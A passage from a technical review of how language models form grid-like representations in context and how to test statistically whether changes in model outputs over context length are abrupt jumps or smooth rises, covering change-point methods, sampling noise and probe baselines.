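The new vector for "bird" is exactly halfway between those for "apple" and "milk", so three previously unrelated points now lie on a straight line in the right order. This happened without any search for a good arrangement.

Individual representations from Llama also fit this account. In the PCA plot, occurrences of "math" that followed "plane" tended to lie between the average positions of "plane" and "math", and those that followed "egg" lay towards "egg". However, a real attention head transforms the vector it copies and can't pass all of it on, and a real model has many heads and layers. The simulation therefore shows only that mixing can produce a grid, not that it produces the grid in Llama.

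### Why does the grid appear so late?

Arditi acknowledges that neighbour mixing doesn't explain when the grid appears. Previous-token heads work from the start of the context, so the grid should appear as soon as each word has followed most of its neighbours, but in Llama it becomes clear only after many more tokens.

Arditi suggests that a theory in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) may fill the gap. Park and colleagues proposed that the model in effect searches for a low-energy arrangement. Yang and colleagues object that this does not explain why a model would do so, or why the energy never reaches zero when zero-energy arrangements are easy to find. In their theory, falling energy is a side effect of attention.

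The analysis uses a simplified transformer in which attention at each layer partly replaces a word's vector with an average of its neighbours' vectors on the grid. Repeated averaging cancels patterns that alternate between neighbours but preserves those that rise steadily from one side of the grid to the other. After many layers, mostly these smooth patterns remain, and PCA displays them as a grid. Neighbours still differ a little under a smooth pattern, so the energy falls but does not reach zero.

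Context length matters because each layer estimates these averages from the text so far. Yang and colleagues prove that the error at position k shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √k, so a context four times as long halves this bound. If errors also build up from layer to layer, a grid that depends on many layers could well need a long context to appear. The theory predicts smooth convergence, with no special context length at which the structure forms.

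Their proof may not apply to the heads that Arditi identified. It assumes that a head attending to neighbours attends to each one roughly in proportion to how often it has appeared. A previous-token head attends to one neighbour at a time, so its output keeps varying as the context grows, and only the average over many occurrences settles down. Induction heads fit the assumption better, since they attend to words that followed earlier occurrences, but the grid remained after 32 of them were removed. Arditi judged this from a PCA plot after a long context. Measuring the standardised energy at many context lengths, with and without induction heads, would show whether those heads affect when the grid appears.

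### Removing the geometry and keeping the heads

Arditi's experiments lack a condition that destroys the geometry and leaves the induction circuits intact. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, came close to testing this. Ransome ran ten walks with the same words in the same places, found the three dimensions that captured most of the grid's geometry across the walks, and erased those dimensions from the model's representations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Erasing three random dimensions left accuracy at 89.7%.

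Ransome also removed 32 "copy heads". Judging by the accuracies, these are probably the heads Arditi calls previous-token heads. Removing them left an accuracy of 28%. Erasing the three dimensions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over the 16 words. Because the two effects added up, Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads improve predictions, but not all of it.

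Park and colleagues had intervened in the opposite direction, moving the representation of the last word in a walk along the first two PCA directions to the average position of a different word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the intervention. Using three directions raised this to 68%.

Both results show that these few dimensions affect the model's predictions, but it is less clear that the map-like arrangement of the words within them does. The same dimensions also help to distinguish the 16 words from one another, and induction heads depend on identifying the current word. If moving a representation from "apple" to "sand" makes the model treat the current word as "sand", its induction heads will retrieve the words that followed "sand", and the predictions will change just as they would if the model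 were using a map. Erasing the dimensions would likewise make the current word harder to identify. A better test would scramble the words' relative positions while keeping every word equally easy to recognise.

### Links that never appeared in the context

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* used a grid of hidden nodes, each with four words of similar meaning. Gemma 2 gave higher logits to words from the correct neighbouring nodes, even for word pairs that never appeared in the context. Exact copying can't explain this, but an induction head that matched similar words could have retrieved a suitable answer without any map of the hidden grid.

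Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired grid and ring contexts that ended in the same word. They replaced the representation of that word in the ring context with its representation from the grid context, then measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. Replacing it at layer 16 moved the preference 60% of the way, and replacing it at layer 30 moved it 99%. In the later layers, the replacement also shifted the model's preference towards grid links that had never appeared in the ring context, which the researchers count as evidence against the model copying links from its context.

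However, those links may well have appeared in the 1,400-token grid context. Induction heads could have retrieved the valid next words by layer 30 of 32, in which case the researchers transplanted the finished answer. Their other main finding is harder to explain by simple copying. When the context mixed grid and ring walks over the same words, PCA revealed both structures in perpendicular sets of directions, whereas they had expected copying to produce a single blend. They didn't test whether neighbour mixing on both walks would give the same result.

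### Structure that the model doesn't use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the learned structure helps with anything besides continuing the walk. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. To avoid the scale artefact, they divided the Dirichlet energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, not just neighbours. They also correlated the distance between two words' representations with the number of steps between the words on the graph.

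In one condition, the walk was the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. By both measures, the representations reflected the graph about equally well in the two conditions. The models reliably chose a valid next word when continuing the walk but struggled when answering the user, even with 1,500 tokens of context.

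Induction circuits explain this well. When the model continues a walk, it predicts directly from the last word, as an induction head does. When it answers a user, formatting tokens separate that word from the prediction, so the model must first retrieve the word and then find what followed it earlier.

In a harder task, the walk was followed by examples of a rule, such as pairs in which the second word lay two steps below the first. Models can't solve this task by copying a neighbour. They reached about 40% accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid but did much better when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, and some scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The models' internal representations of the words reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk.

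Models can sometimes use the map. In the experiment described earlier, Matsutani and colleagues found that solved demonstrations on other grids helped models with the same kind of task but did not lower the normalised energy of the walk. Performance can therefore improve considerably while the energy, which was supposed to change first, stays level.

### Precursor, by-product or partial cause

There is reasonably good evidence that internal reorganisation comes before correct answers in graph tracing, since this order held across several models and graph shapes when the output was measured with a continuous score. How much earlier it comes is much less certain, because that depends on how one defines the start of each change and possibly on how the model learns the word list.

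The order in which the geometry and the accuracy appear can't settle whether the geometry causes the accuracy, because Arditi's account allows the same order. Previous-token heads are enough to create the geometry, but a correct prediction also requires induction heads to find the right earlier positions and outweigh the model's ordinary expectations about text. If the geometry is a by-product of the first half of this circuit, it could easily appear before the second half produces good answers. It could still be a useful early sign of those answers, as by-products often are.

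The interventions support a partial causal role for the dimensions that contain the geometry. Accuracy dropped by 20 points, which is substantial, but most of it survived, and the dimensions may matter because they identify words. It seems most likely that the model solves this task mainly by copying, and that the visible grid is largely a consequence of copying, though later predictions use some of the same information. Given the experiments on unseen links, the model may also be making real inferences about the graph.

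Lepori and colleagues' results also limit what researchers could forecast from the geometry. The same structure formed in both of their conditions, but good predictions followed in only one, so a researcher who took falling energy as a sign of coming success would have been wrong about the other condition. Calculating the energy also requires knowing the graph in advance, which is possible in a designed experiment but rarely in an ordinary conversation.

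Repeating the interventions at many context lengths would be more informative than comparing the two curves again. If the geometry helps cause the rise in accuracy, erasing it should delay the rise or make it less steep. If the geometry is only a by-product, scrambling it while keeping every word recognisable should leave accuracy unchanged at every context length.

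## How many context lengths must be measured to tell a jump from a steep rise?

Researchers often increase context length by a constant factor between tests, so that a few tests cover a wide range. In the worked example, where the target's log-odds after N shots are −6 + √N, tests at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 shots would give probabilities of 0.007, 0.018, 0.12, 0.88 and almost 1. These results look like a jump between 16 and 64 shots, even though each added shot in that range raises the probability by no more than about 0.02.

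A second model that stayed at 0.12 from 16 to 39 shots, then jumped to 0.88 at the 40th, would give practically the same five readings, so no one could use those readings to tell the two models apart.

### Halving the spacing

The remedy is to measure more context lengths inside the gap and track the largest difference between neighbouring readings. On a smooth curve, this difference shrinks roughly in proportion to the spacing between lengths. If the curve jumps, the difference stops shrinking once it reaches the size of the jump.

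| Spacing between 16 and 64 shots | Lengths measured | Largest step, smooth model | Largest step, jumping model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 49 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Five lengths are enough to separate these two models, but smaller jumps need closer spacing. Suppose a curve rises smoothly and also jumps by 0.10 at one shot. The smooth part climbs by about 0.02 per shot at its steepest, so the smooth rise there between measurements 12 shots apart is larger than the jump. The jump stands out only when measurements are well under five shots apart. The number of lengths needed therefore depends on the smallest jump that would matter and on how steep the rest of the curve is.

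Aït-Sahalia and Jacod (2009), in *Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process*, turned the comparison of two spacings into a formal test for share prices and similar series. In its simplest version, the statistic is

S = (sum of |step|⁴ at double spacing) / (sum of |step|⁴ at the original spacing)

The fourth power makes a few large steps count for far more than many small ones. Share prices move randomly at every instant, and for such series S approaches 1 if the path contains a jump and 2 if it doesn't. The worked example has no such random movement, so if there is no jump, halving the spacing gives twice as many steps, each about half as large, and S approaches 8. For the spacings of 24 and 12 shots in the table, S is 7.3 for the smooth model and 1 for the jumping one.

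The test assumes measurements without error. Independent errors produce steps whose typical size doesn't depend on the spacing. Doubling the spacing therefore halves the number of steps without making them larger, so S falls towards 0.5. On this test, noise looks much more like a jump than a smooth curve.

*Adaptive Test for Jump* (2026) combines this ratio with a statistic based on the largest single step, because the ratio works best when the evidence for jumps is spread over many steps. It also cites comparisons in which no jump test was best at every sampling frequency. Aït-Sahalia and Jacod point out that a path without jumps shows only that none occurred on that path, so a smooth curve in one conversation doesn't rule out a jump in the next.

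### Logarithmic spacing

A logarithmic axis adds a considerable upward bend to the curve in the worked example. The probability rises 2.8 times as fast per shot at 36 shots as at 9, but 11 times as fast per doubling of the context, which is the rate a logarithmic chart shows.

Lengths evenly spaced on this axis also leave the largest gaps late in the sweep. In the original series, three of the five lengths are at 16 shots or below, where the probability hardly changes. Adding one length between each pair of neighbours, at 2, 8, 32 and 128 shots, puts only one new reading in the critical gap.

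The choice of axis can't create a jump, because it stretches the curve horizontally without changing the height of any step. The refinement test therefore gives the same result on either axis, as long as the spacing between measured context lengths, counted in shots, keeps shrinking. In an appendix, Park and colleagues describe the change in graph tracing as "abrupt, discontinuous", but the break they fitted was a change of slope on a logarithmic axis.

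### Sampling noise

When a researcher has to estimate the probability by counting sampled answers, noise limits how far refinement can go. If p is the probability and n the number of answers at each length, the difference between two neighbouring lengths has a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

Near p = 0.5, resolving a difference of 0.02 at two standard errors takes 5,000 answers per length. Resolving a difference of 0.25, the largest step when lengths are 12 shots apart, takes only 32. Halving the spacing halves the step, so it requires four times as many answers at each of twice as many lengths, or about eight times as many in total. Resolving differences of 0.02 across all 49 lengths from 16 to 64 shots would take 245,000 answers.

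Too few answers can also create apparent jumps. With 100 answers per length, the standard error of the difference between adjacent lengths is 0.07 near p = 0.5, and the largest of 48 such differences will usually be well above 0.1 by chance. Because of this noise, the largest step levels off as the spacing shrinks, just like it would at a real jump.

Reading the probability directly from the model removes this noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of an average score into two parts:

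Var(average) = [Var(x) + E(σ²) / K] / n

Here n is the number of questions, x is a question's true average score, σ² is the variance of the model's answers to one question, and K is the number of answers sampled per question. Using the model's probabilities directly eliminates the second term. If the questions' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using them directly cuts the variance by two thirds compared with sampling one answer per question, while sampling four answers cuts it by half.

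Making the model always give its most probable answer also removes the randomness, but Miller advises against it. On true-or-false questions whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, because it turns every probability into a 0 or a 1. In a context sweep, it would also bring back the threshold that hides gradual change.

Reading each question more precisely does not reduce the first term, the variation between questions, and it does not reduce the variation between contexts either. Suppose the log-odds at 36 shots vary across sets of examples with a standard deviation of 1. The probability then has a standard deviation of about 0.21. Even with exact readings, a researcher who draws new contexts at every length would need about 870 contexts per length to resolve a difference of 0.02.

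### Extending one context or drawing new ones

Extending the same contexts is far more efficient. The researcher draws a set of contexts once and lengthens each of them shot by shot. A context with unusually persuasive examples at 35 shots still has them at 36, so most of the variation cancels in the difference. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two language models on one set of questions. With A and B as the two scores on each question, or here as two lengths of each context,

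Var(average difference) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

If each context's log-odds in the example differed from the average by the same amount at every length, extending the same ten contexts would measure the average step at 36 shots more precisely than drawing 870 new contexts at each length. Real shots vary in how much they add to the log-odds, so the advantage will be smaller.

However, readings from one context aren't independent. A strange example at shot 20 stays in the context through shot 60, so it can raise or lower forty readings together. Treating those readings as independent makes the error bars much too narrow. Miller found a similar problem on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

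Resampling whole sequences solves this. From 200 extended contexts, the researcher draws 200 at random with replacement, keeping each context's curve whole, and recalculates the result. Repeating this 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average, because a formula gives the interval, but the location of a fitted break is not a simple average. Resampling is less reliable for the largest step, because noise tends to inflate the largest of many steps.

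Using new contexts at each length helps separate the effect of length from the effect of any particular example's content. Reordering the examples in an extended context does the same.

### Jumps that average into a smooth curve

The researcher has to apply the refinement test within individual contexts because jumps at different lengths can average into exactly the worked example's curve. Half of the contexts would then jump between about 24 and 50 shots. The average would pass every test for smoothness, with a largest step of 0.02, even though each context contains a step of 1.

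Averaging across learners can make sudden jumps look like a gradual rise. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy in a single step. Because the steps came at different points in 100 blocks of six trials, the average curve rose gradually throughout, unlike any individual learner's. Averaging within one learner can have the same effect. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, explain that averaging performance over each training session hides rapid improvements within it. Reporting a model's average accuracy for "10 to 20 shots", or smoothing its accuracy with a moving average, could hide a jump in the same way.

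One solution is to line up the curves at the point where each learner first reaches a criterion, then average them. When Smith and Ell did this with people learning to sort images by a rule, accuracy rose from about 0.56 before the criterion to 0.97 after it, mostly between two neighbouring blocks.

Aligning curves at the criterion can exaggerate a jump, though. The block just before the criterion can't contain a high score, or the criterion would have been met earlier, and the blocks just after it can't contain low ones. Smith and Ell simulated 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the jump and found that the distortion was negligible at the accuracies people had shown, but it would matter more for a smaller change. In a context sweep, the researcher can avoid most of the distortion by using one set of test questions to find each context's crossing point and another to measure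 the curve.

Examining single cases doesn't always show whether a change is a jump or a steep rise. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a study of brain signals in animals, about half of the individual trials fitted a steady ramp best and half fitted a single step. The researchers favoured the ramp on other evidence. Language models are easier to study because a researcher can replay the same context as often as necessary and read the probability without noise.

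There is some evidence of rapid change within single contexts. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, showed GPT-3.5 a repeating pattern of heads and tails and asked whether the sequence was random. As they added flips, the model quickly went from high confidence that the sequence was random to high confidence that it wasn't. They interpret this as the model selecting one hypothesis at a time, since averaging over hypotheses would give a gradual change. They also suggest that the smooth curves in other studies of in-context learning may hide similar transitions.

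A sharp curve is doubtful evidence of selection. Strict selection would put the whole change at one flip, but a Bayesian learner that averages the two hypotheses would also produce a curve that looks sharp on a chart covering dozens of flips. The next flip has a probability of one half under a fair coin and 1 under the repeating pattern, so each flip that fits doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. The learner's probability for the pattern would therefore rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in six or seven flips.

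### Three ways to look for a change point

A change point is a context length at which a fitted statistical model changes its level or slope. Methods for finding change points differ in what they assume about the curve between changes.

Piecewise regression fits straight lines that meet at a break. With one break at length τ, the model is

y = a + bN + c·max(0, N − τ)

where c is the change in slope. The researcher tries every possible τ, fits a, b and c by least squares, and keeps the τ with the smallest squared error. This version can find only a change of slope. To allow a jump as well, the researcher adds a constant that applies from τ onwards.

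Penalised segmentation can find many changes at once. It chooses the segments that minimise

(sum of the costs of all segments) + β × (number of change points)

If each segment is flat, its cost is the squared distance of the readings from their average. The penalty β stops the method from putting every reading in its own segment. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced the widely used algorithm PELT, which finds the exact minimum. It works through the sequence from the start. For each length s, it considers every earlier length t at which the last change might have occurred:

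F(s) = minimum over t of [F(t) + cost of the readings from t + 1 to s + β]

Here F(s) is the lowest total for the readings up to s, starting from F(0) = −β. The algorithm saves time by permanently discarding any t that can no longer be the best choice. Its speed guarantee assumes that longer data contain more changes, and Killick and colleagues note that this need not hold when someone measures a fixed period more finely. A dense sweep likewise measures a fixed range of context lengths more finely, but with a few hundred lengths the computing time hardly matters.

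PELT with flat segments can find changes in a straight ramp. Take the readings 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with a penalty of β = 0.05 for each change point. The lowest total of squared error plus penalties is 0.40 with no change points, 0.15 with one, 0.14 with two and 0.17 with three, so PELT reports two. A larger β would remove them, along with any real jumps of similar size. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension that computes the best segmentation for a whole range of penalties. This doesn't remove the dependence on β, but it shows how large it is.

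Bayesian detection starts with prior probabilities for the number and positions of the change points and updates them using the readings. It gives a probability for each possible number of change points and for a change point at each length. These probabilities express uncertainty better than a single list of change points, but they cover only the models the researcher has allowed. If those models all consist of straight lines, a curved rise will count as evidence for a change point.

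### The rival has to be a smooth curve

Comparing the fit of one straight line with that of two can easily suggest a jump when the data follow a smooth S-curve. Suppose a researcher measures the S-curve in the worked example, without noise, at 13 lengths spaced 8 shots apart from 0 to 96. One straight line leaves a total squared error of 0.113, while two separate lines, with a break after 56 shots, leave 0.015. The usual penalties for extra parameters would be far too small to cancel this improvement, so the comparison strongly favours the two lines.

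The result changes when the two lines are compared with a smooth curve. An ordinary logistic curve has the wrong shape for these data, because its log-odds rise in proportion to N instead of √N. It still fits with an error below 0.008, half that of the two lines, using only two parameters.

This is a general weakness of methods that assume straight or flat segments. *Statistical methods for estimating ecological breakpoints and prediction intervals* (2017) recommends two breakpoints for data that approximate a logistic curve. Those breakpoints may usefully mark where a response speeds up and levels off, but they come from the statistical model. In *Multiscale Jump Testing and Estimation Under Complex Temporal Dynamics*, Wu and Zhou (2019) warn that methods built for flat segments typically report many spurious jumps on smoothly varying data.

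Their own method tests for jumps on top of a smooth trend. At each point, it applies a filter that compares the readings on either side, using windows of many widths. As the window narrows, the filter's output approaches zero where the curve is smooth and the size of the jump where there is one. This is the refinement test with averaging added to reduce noise. However, the theory is for long series, and one of their examples has more than 63,000 measurements. With 49 context lengths, a narrow window contains very few readings.

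Researchers can also look for changes without choosing a target answer. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold and Schäfer, 2024) adapts methods from physics to measure the statistical distance between a model's output distributions, which can reveal changes nobody thought to look for. But a steep, smooth rise also makes neighbouring distributions differ more than usual, so a peak in the distance still has to be checked with the refinement test.

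### Forking Paths

The most detailed searches for real jumps have followed models as they write. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single token can change the answer a model eventually reaches. Context length here means how much reasoning the model has written so far.

They first had GPT-3.5 write a complete response by always choosing the most probable token. Then, for every token in that response, they sampled 30 continuations from each alternative with a probability of at least 5% and recorded the final answers. Weighting these answers by the token probabilities gives an outcome distribution, which is the chance of each final answer if the model continues from that point.

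One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome. At the next token the model wrote "Mia", the start of a wrong name, and Mia Sara became by far the most likely answer. An ordinary confidence check at the end of the response would have shown near-certainty in the wrong answer and missed the earlier uncertainty.

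The researchers reduced each outcome distribution to its distance from the first. They then used Bayesian change-point detection with straight-line segments to find such changes automatically. They accepted a change when the probability of at least one change point was more than nine times the probability of none. They tested 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

| Task | Responses with at least one change point |
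|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| MMLU exam questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| AQuA, multiple-choice algebra | 30% |
| GSM8k, school mathematics | 27% |
| Choosing the ending of a story | 7% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |

These percentages are less certain than the individual examples. The test compared a change point only with a single straight line, so a smooth S-curve could also have counted as a change. With 30 continuations, a probability near one half has a standard error of 0.09. The software also rescales each series, which turned tiny fluctuations in nearly flat series into false change points until the researchers adjusted its settings and added a little noise. Some changes might also have been missed, because if a model starts with all its probability on A and later moves it all from B to C, the distance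 from the start stays the same.

The collapse at "Mia" is harder to dismiss, but it is understandable, because the rest of the reasoning relies on the answer given by that new token. Other changes came at apparently trivial tokens, such as an opening bracket in a sum about electricity use. Improbable tokens don't explain the change points, which were, if anything, slightly more common at tokens the model had given a high probability.

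### Forking Fast

With 30 continuations per token, it was hard to tell how much of the remaining movement was real. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with far more samples. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

The study tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 MMLU questions. For every question, the researchers sampled 200 continuations at each token for Llama and at each sentence for DeepSeek. For two questions, they sampled 1,000. The dataset totaled 1.77 billion tokens.

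The researchers compared outcome distributions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If one distribution gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. To measure noise, they divided the samples at each position into separate groups and measured the distance between the groups' distributions. If the samples are independent, this distance should fall in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of samples per group. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, that is a slope of −0.5, and the measured slope was −0.49.

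With hundreds of continuations, the curves became smooth or nearly flat over long stretches, so most of the jitter in the small samples was sampling noise. A few sharp changes remained, some within a single token. These are good evidence of real jumps, because the researchers measured every token and the changes didn't shrink as the noise did.

A change that looks smooth may still contain small jumps. When two answers are tied, even 1,000 continuations can't reliably reveal a difference below about 0.045 between neighbouring tokens. Some of the smallest reported forks may also be sampling noise. The researchers counted a fork when neighbouring distributions differed by more than 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. With 200 continuations and two tied answers, noise alone could exceed 0.10 in up to about one pair in 20, and 0.15 in about one pair in 370.

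*Forking Fast* also measured what happens when a researcher skips tokens. With 30 continuations at each measured position, these were the average errors within ten tokens of a fork:

| Spacing | Error near forks |
|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0.067 |
| 8 tokens | 0.094 |
| 16 tokens | 0.159 |
| 32 to 64 tokens | about 0.16 |

The error stops growing when measurements are 16 tokens apart because at that spacing they effectively miss the fork. Wider spacing increased the error much less away from forks, so a researcher who judged the spacing by the average error over the whole response could easily conclude that sparse measurements were good enough.

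The researchers combined PELT with smoothing to reduce the number of samples needed. PELT first divides the response at likely forks. Within each segment, the method pools answers from nearby positions, giving closer positions more weight, to follow slow drift without blurring the forks. It selects the penalty and smoothing width by testing how well each setting predicts samples left out of the fit. At a spacing of four tokens, smoothing helped as much as taking 5 times as many samples when S was 5 and 3.3 times as many when S was 30, but it gave no benefit when S was 100.

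Smoothing without the segmentation step kept at least 93% of the overall improvement but was noticeably worse near forks. In one example, the error was 0.27 without segmentation and 0.009 with it. The full method was no better than the raw data at forks larger than 0.15, and slightly worse at the largest ones. It therefore helps least with large changes, which matter most but are also the easiest to see without it.

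Its error bars were also too narrow. On the questions used to develop the method, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 48–64% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend using the estimates without the intervals. They also found a bug in *ruptures*, a popular change-point detection library. If a user supplies a custom cost function in the wrong form, the library silently replaces it with squared error and still returns a list of change points. The substitution changed the number of segments considerably, although deliberately using squared error made little difference to the final smoothed curves.

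Both studies show that jumps can remain even with a continuous score, dense measurement and heavy sampling, so a researcher shouldn't assume that every apparent jump will disappear with better measurement. But both concern multi-step answers that a model writes itself, and neither shows that a model's answer jumps as a user adds examples or arguments. *Forking Fast* also tested only two fairly small models on one kind of question.

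### A practical sweep

A researcher might start with about 200 contexts and extend each one, doubling the number of shots from 1 to 256 and measuring the target's log-odds at each length. These nine lengths are enough to locate the rise, which in the worked example would lie mostly between 16 and 64 shots.

The next sweep measures every fourth shot in that range, which adds ten lengths. The largest step on the smooth curve is now 0.085, so a jump of 0.10 or more would stand out. The researcher then finds the largest step in each context separately and measures the three lengths inside it. This takes 22 lengths per context instead of 256. If the rise happens at very different lengths in different contexts, the second sweep has to cover a wider range.

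Measuring more context lengths takes little extra computation when the model's probabilities are available. The contexts share their opening text, so the software can store the computation for the first 16 shots and reuse it when measuring 20 shots.

The researcher fits a smooth model and a broken model to, say, 150 of the contexts. The smooth model could be the formula b + γN^(1−α), with b and γ allowed to vary between contexts. The broken model adds a jump whose position also varies. The researcher then calculates the probability of the complete curves of the 50 remaining contexts under each model. For the broken model, this probability is averaged over all the positions where the jump might have occurred, so the model gains no advantage from having the best position picked after the curve is seen.

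Leaving out whole contexts matters because neighbouring readings from the same context are so similar that predicting one from another is a weak test. The choice of score also matters. *Cross-validation for change-point regression* (2021) shows that scoring predictions by squared error can systematically give too many or too few change points, even when the changes are easy to detect. A useful check is to generate artificial curves from the fitted smooth model, add realistic noise, and run the entire procedure on them. If it reports jumps in 30% of these curves, finding one in the real data is only weak evidence of an abrupt change.

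Even if a broken model does better in this comparison, the result can't distinguish a jump from a smooth rise that takes less than one shot. Reporting the share of the total change that falls within a single shot, with an interval from resampling whole contexts, is more informative than calling the change "sudden".

### Detecting a change while a conversation is under way

All of this requires the complete curve, but someone monitoring a live conversation has only the readings so far. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) handles this case by tracking the probability of every possible run length, which is the number of readings since the last change. Each new reading either extends the run by one or resets it to zero.

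Detectors of this general kind can do poorly on conversations. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several on conversations with scheduled changes. In one experiment, with the detectors set to give false alarms in 5% of cases, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the changes. Another experiment took rules developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied them to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. One rule caught 6 of 18 changes in Llama and 1 of 18 in Gemma. A different rule signalled in 11 of the 18 Llama conversations with changes, but also in 6 of the 12 without any. For Gemma, it signalled in 16 of the 18 with changes and 3 of the 12 without.

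One monitor needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the first 20 windows, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first scheduled change came at turn 34. The more serious problem was that the models' performance began to decline at turn 1, even in the conversations meant to show normal behaviour. A detector that uses the opening turns as a stable reference will then either include the decline in its baseline or report it as a change. A better reference would be the smooth decline measured in many ordinary conversations of the same length.

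## Do internal measurements give earlier warning than output probabilities?

In the invented table of layers and context lengths, layer 20 gives no earlier warning than a suitable threshold on the output's log-odds. The target's log-odds at layer 20 are always 1.5 plus half its log-odds at the output, so they reach zero when the output's log-odds reach −3, which happens after 9 shots. The greedy answer changes at 36 shots, so an alarm set at either threshold gives 27 shots of warning.

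If researchers can choose the threshold freely, almost any continuous measure can cross it before the greedy answer changes. A fair test compares the internal measure with output log-odds at the same context lengths and requires it to improve on the log-odds' prediction of that change.

### Adding to the output's prediction

One way to run the comparison is to predict whether the answer will flip within the next few turns:

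log-odds of a flip = a + b·ℓₜ + c·(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + d·zₜ

Here ℓₜ is the output's log-odds after turn t, and zₜ is the internal measure, such as a probe logit. The researcher fits the formula with and without the last term, then compares the two fits' predictions on held-out conversations. The last term adds nothing if, for example, zₜ = 0.5ℓₜ + 1.5. The longer formula should predict better if zₜ contains information that the output doesn't.

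The shorter formula should be as strong as the researcher can make it. It needs a term for context length, because if most conversations flip around turn 8, anything that rises steadily with the turn number will predict flips. The text itself is another competing predictor. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) trained a probe on a model's representations to identify the path the model had not chosen in a small symbolic world. The probe's accuracy on pairs of cases was 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. In a later version of the task, knowing the chosen path was enough to work out the other by elimination, so even a successful probe would have proved little.

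Output log-odds also need careful measurement. In *BayesBench* (2026), models receive evidence about a personal dispute one piece at a time. After each piece, the researchers append a two-option question about who was in the wrong, read the probabilities of "A" and "B", and delete the question before continuing. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the probabilities to reduce the effect of any preference for one letter.

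Averaging the log-odds works better for detecting early change than averaging the probabilities. Suppose the true log-odds are −4, and a preference for "A" adds 3 in one order and subtracts 3 in the other. The log-odds still average to −4, but the probabilities average to 0.13, even though the true probability is only 0.018.

Probabilities can also make the output look less informative than it is. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) took yes-or-no readings from models during persuasion, and 83.3% of the readings were close to one extreme. A probe logit could easily seem to move before probabilities like these, because a probability near an extreme changes little even when the underlying logit shifts.

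### Onset rules and false alarms

The researcher also has to decide in advance when a measure counts as having changed. A rule might require the measure to stay beyond a threshold for two turns in a row. The warning then dates from the second turn, because the rule isn't met until then.

Probe scores, like performance, can change most at the start of a conversation, so the first turn is a poor reference point. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked probe scores for four concepts over ten turns in eight models. The average wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations between turns 1 and 10, but by only 0.17 between turns 2 and 10.

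*DialFork* (2026), a test of finding the turn where a dialogue goes off track, includes a rule that raises an alarm at the first large jump in surprisal (negative log-probability). Its threshold is the 95th percentile of the dialogues' largest jumps. If a researcher calibrates a threshold this way on conversations whose answers never change, about 5% of such conversations will produce a false alarm, whatever their length. If the threshold were instead the 95th percentile of single readings, 64% of conversations with 20 independent readings would produce at least one false alarm.

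*DialFork* also scores a predictor that always names the first turn and is off by 5.64 turns on average. This predictor would rank first if only early warning counted, so lead times are comparable only when the internal and output measures have the same false-alarm rate. Studies should also report missed flips, because a detector that catches only the slowest changes will have long lead times.

The last requirement is a causal check. If the internal measure reflects something that drives the change, moving the representation along the measured direction should make the answer flip earlier or later. A measure that tracks only a by-product of the change can still give good warning, but there is less reason to expect it to work on another topic or in another model.

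### Probes against output baselines

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) makes this comparison more carefully than most studies, using 155 sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one set, about kinetic energy, the laboratory floor grows from 10 to 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly every time, but its log-probability for the right answer fell by 1.03 nats.

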